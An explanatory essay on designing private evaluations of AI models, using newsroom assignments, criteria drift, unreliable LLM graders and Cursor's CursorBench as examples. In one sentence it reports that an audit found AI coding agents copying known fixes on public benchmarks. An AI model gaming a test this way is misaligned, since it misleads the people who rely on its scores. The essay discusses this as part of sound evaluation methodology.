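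The assignment stays in the test even if the newsroom rejects or abandons the story. Without such cases, nobody can measure how often a model raises a false alarm. The editor must also record why the work stopped. If the reporter checked the contracts and found nothing wrong, then "no sign of fraud" is a correct answer. If the reporter ran out of time, the truth is still unknown, and graders can assess only the model's reasoning.

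A different editor grades the answers and the reporter's own first memo, all in the same format and with names removed to guard against prejudice for or against AI. The grader also shouldn't know whether the story ran, because outcome bias may make a cautious memo seem timid once a scandal has broken. If a second editor grades a sample independently, the newsroom can see how much its graders disagree.

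The newsroom needs to retire old test items because models may train on a story once it is published, and because the newsroom's work changes. It can keep using an item for any model that has no web access and whose knowledge cutoff precedes the story's publication. When the newsroom replaces old items with new ones, it should run at least one old model on the new items to check whether they are harder.

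These steps don't solve the problem of small samples. Suppose two models each attempt 50 assignments, graded pass or fail, and get different grades on 12 of them. If the models were equally good, each of those 12 would be like a coin toss. One model would have to win at least ten of them for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. A newsroom can therefore detect a large difference within a few months, but not a small one.

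Sending a source's documents to a commercial model may break a promise to that source. The newsroom can run an open model on its own computers instead, but then it can test only open models on its most sensitive assignments.

### Criteria that change during grading

Writing criteria in advance is hard because people often discover what they want only when they see the answers. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in nine developers who used language models at work. The developers tested a model that picked out the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria, which the developers could edit. They then marked answers good or bad, and EvalGen looked for automatic checks that agreed with their marks.

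Five of the nine developers wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistake, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two developers, for example, had required every extracted item to be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke this rule, both wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Another hadn't considered whether "#Nike" could count as "Nike" until both forms turned up. One developer twice marked an answer bad just to stay consistent with earlier marks.

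Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. They doubt that more time would end it, because people adapt their criteria to the answers they see, and a new model or prompt brings new answers. They compare it to teachers changing a marking scheme after seeing common errors, then regrading earlier work. The study was small, with one main task, and its longest sessions lasted little more than an hour, so it can't show whether criteria would eventually settle. But it casts doubt on whether a careful expert can write a complete list of criteria beforehand.

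Some of these changes improve a test and others weaken it. An editor who adds a rule against invented quotations after seeing one has learned something about good work. Relaxing a rule because the model keeps breaking it fits the standard to the model's performance, and can raise the pass rate a lot. Suppose each item a model extracts has a 90% chance of being a proper noun and every answer contains five items. If all five must be proper nouns, 59% of answers pass (0.9⁵). If at least three must be, 99% pass, although the model is no better. The looser rule may still be right, but only if the job justifies it.

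The advice to fix criteria in advance is easier to reconcile with this finding if the newsroom distinguishes seeing the finished story, which gives graders hindsight, from seeing models' answers, which led to the useful discoveries in Shankar's study. Graders can practise on unlabelled answers to earlier assignments, revise their criteria, and then fix them for the new assignments without seeing the stories that result. If a new kind of mistake appears later, they can add a criterion, regrade every model's answers and report the scores under both versions.

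Later research supports parts of this procedure. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), experts in nutrition and mathematics teaching wrote criteria before and after seeing a model's answer. The criteria they wrote beforehand drew on professional knowledge well beyond the prompt, which is a reason to draft criteria before looking at answers. *RubricCraft* (2026), which covers criteria that emerge where solutions differ, cites Shankar's study as its closest precedent.

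*RubricArmor* (2026) uses a language model to review each change proposed later. The model approves a change only if the task justifies it, it catches a confirmed fault and it doesn't exclude valid answers. The proper-noun change wouldn't pass because it catches no fault.

An organisation can also check its automatic graders against a set of known failures. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes how MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, revised the wording of its graders after too many false alarms. After the revision, the share of benchmark items flagged by its student-safety grader fell from 1.41% to 0.24%, and the grader still caught every case in a pool of serious failures. The company had also replaced a single AI judge with a panel, so the new wording may explain only part of the improvement.

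Revising a criterion has no effect if the grader ignores it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for 1,000 health conversations and left the answers unchanged. A grader that followed the criteria would have reversed its verdict every time, but the graders did so in only 17% to 32% of cases, depending on the model. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may not have been true opposites. Still, a newsroom that uses an AI grader should reverse a few of its own criteria and check whether the verdicts change.

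### CursorBench

Cursor, the coding company whose audit of public benchmarks found agents copying known fixes, built one of the best-known tests of this kind. According to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), a tool called Cursor Blame traces code that Cursor's engineers commit in their daily work back to the request they gave an AI agent. That request becomes the task, and the engineer's pull request becomes the reference answer, though an AI grader can accept other solutions.

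The requests are short and often vague. In a disguised example from Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), an engineer complains that a program reported failure although its second and third attempts had succeeded. The request points to 35 lines of code and to the logs, which contain unrelated warnings. The cause is a bug in another tool, which carries an error over from one attempt to the next. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes a task that consists of an error message and the word "fix", and another in which the user blames the wrong part of the program.

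The median CursorBench task has a description of 390 characters and a reference solution that changes 181 lines. The public benchmarks in Cursor's comparison have median descriptions of 1,185 to 3,055 characters, and the median fix in SWE-bench Verified and Multilingual is 7 to 10 lines long. CursorBench is therefore closer to how Cursor's engineers work. But because its tasks come from committed code, it leaves out requests that the engineers gave up on, just as a newsroom test built from published stories would leave out abandoned ones.

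Using internal sessions does not rule out training contamination, although Cursor says it avoids it completely. Every task began as a request to an AI model, and the company that ran the model may have kept the request.

According to the commentary, Cursor refreshes the tasks every two to three months, which limits any leak and keeps the test hard. Version 3.1 added planning and code review and changed the grading criteria for some older tasks. Version 4.0 added longer jobs. Scores from different versions are not comparable. Claude Fable 5 reached 72.9% on an earlier version, while the later Fable 5.1 scored 51.8% on version 4.0 at the same setting. Readers can still compare the many models that Cursor ranks on the new version. Cursor warns on its leaderboard that small differences may be due to chance, but gives neither the number of tasks nor margins of error.

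Heule and Katz explain in *Continually improving our agent harness* that Cursor also runs live experiments, giving users different versions of its *harness*, the software that connects a model to files and tools. Cursor then measures the "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's code that is still in the project after fixed periods. A language model also reads users' replies for signs of satisfaction, such as moving on to the next feature, or dissatisfaction, such as pasting in an error message. In one experiment, using a more expensive model to summarise earlier context made almost no difference, so Cursor dropped the idea.

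Such experiments could show whether CursorBench scores predict what users experience, and in March 2026 Cursor published a chart to support that claim. The commentary reads off both measures for four models, with a high score better on CursorBench and a low one better in live use:

| Model | CursorBench | Live measure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 40.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 43.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55.3 | 29.4 |
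| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.2 | 37.9 |

If the two measures agreed, the live figures would rise down the table, but the correlation is about 0.4 in the wrong direction. Four models are too few to refute Cursor's claim. The commentary may also have misread the chart, since it gives the model GLM-5 a CursorBench score of 49.3, while Cursor's report gives 42.7. Outsiders can't settle the matter without the underlying data.

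### A test whose owner sells a model

Cursor also develops its own models, called Composer, and ranks them against its suppliers' models. In March 2026, Composer 2 came second of ten models on CursorBench but fifth on SWE-bench Multilingual; all ten ran in Cursor's software. Its successor, Composer 2.5, was third on several independent coding benchmarks but ahead on CursorBench at default settings, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

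Composer may really be better at the kinds of task Cursor's users bring, because Cursor trains it on such tasks in its own software. But the company also runs CursorBench on new versions of Composer before releasing them, sometimes several times a day, according to Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer*. Repeated use can inflate a score even if nobody trains on the tasks. If chance variation in scores has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best scorer among ten equally good versions will score about 3 points too high on average. Cursor says it uses the test to catch versions that have got worse, not to pick the top scorer, so the real effect is probably smaller.

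The newest results don't suggest that Cursor rigs the test. On version 4.0, Cursor's own Composer 2.5 scored 27.7% and came 73rd of 81 entries, many of them the same model at different settings. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 57.8%. But Cursor also has ties to xAI, whose Grok models are on the same leaderboard. SpaceX and xAI supplied computing power for training Composer in 2026, according to the tracker Amplifying, and SpaceX reportedly held an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion. Anthropic calls Cursor an "unusually neutral" judge, but its own models lead the ranking.

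Even an honest score may not carry over to other software. Heule and Katz say that Cursor spends weeks adapting its harness to each new model it gets early access to. The commentary cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 78% when researchers changed only the software around it. LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026) therefore advises readers to use the scores to choose a model for work in Cursor, not to find the best model in general. LLMReference and Epoch AI both copy their figures from Cursor's leaderboard, so neither independently confirms the company's results.

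CursorBench is probably more relevant to a team that uses Cursor on a large codebase than a public set of small bug fixes would be. A company with different tools or different work has much less reason to rely on it.

### Sharing a test without its documents

Organisations can share their methods more easily than their data. A newsroom can take a notebook from the journalism cookbook, replace the documents and criteria with its own, and publish the rest. Soma's *From Vibes to Scores* similarly teaches journalists to build their own test sets. MagicSchool treats its full grading criteria as a trade secret but published anonymised excerpts from before and after its revisions, and Cursor published disguised tasks. Outsiders can learn from such examples but can't use them to check a score, because the company chose which ones to show.

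Another approach is to write an organisation's own standards into the task. In FrontierCode, Lu and colleagues give the model a short request together with the project's rules on testing and style. Newsrooms could do the same with a shared set of invented assignments, with each newsroom adding its own style guide and using its own graders. If the newsrooms ranked the models in the same order, a shared test would be enough for that kind of work.

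Newsrooms could also agree on a procedure, run the same models on their private assignments and exchange only the results. Suppose five newsrooms each test two models on 40 assignments, the models get different verdicts on a quarter of them, and one model leads by 10 points. In a single newsroom, the standard error of that lead is about 8 points, so the lead could easily be luck. Across all 200 assignments, the standard error is about 3.5 points. If the newsrooms' results differ by more than chance would explain, their work probably differs, and each should give more weight to its own result than to the average.

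This arrangement depends on trust, since no newsroom can read the others' assignments. An editor from one newsroom could grade a sample at another under a confidentiality agreement. Newsrooms could also publish retired items so that outsiders can check them for unfair wording or criteria, as OpenAI did with public coding tasks. Abandoned investigations would be the hardest to release, because they may name people who did nothing wrong. The published items would therefore come mostly from successful stories, and outsiders still could not check how the test handles dead ends.
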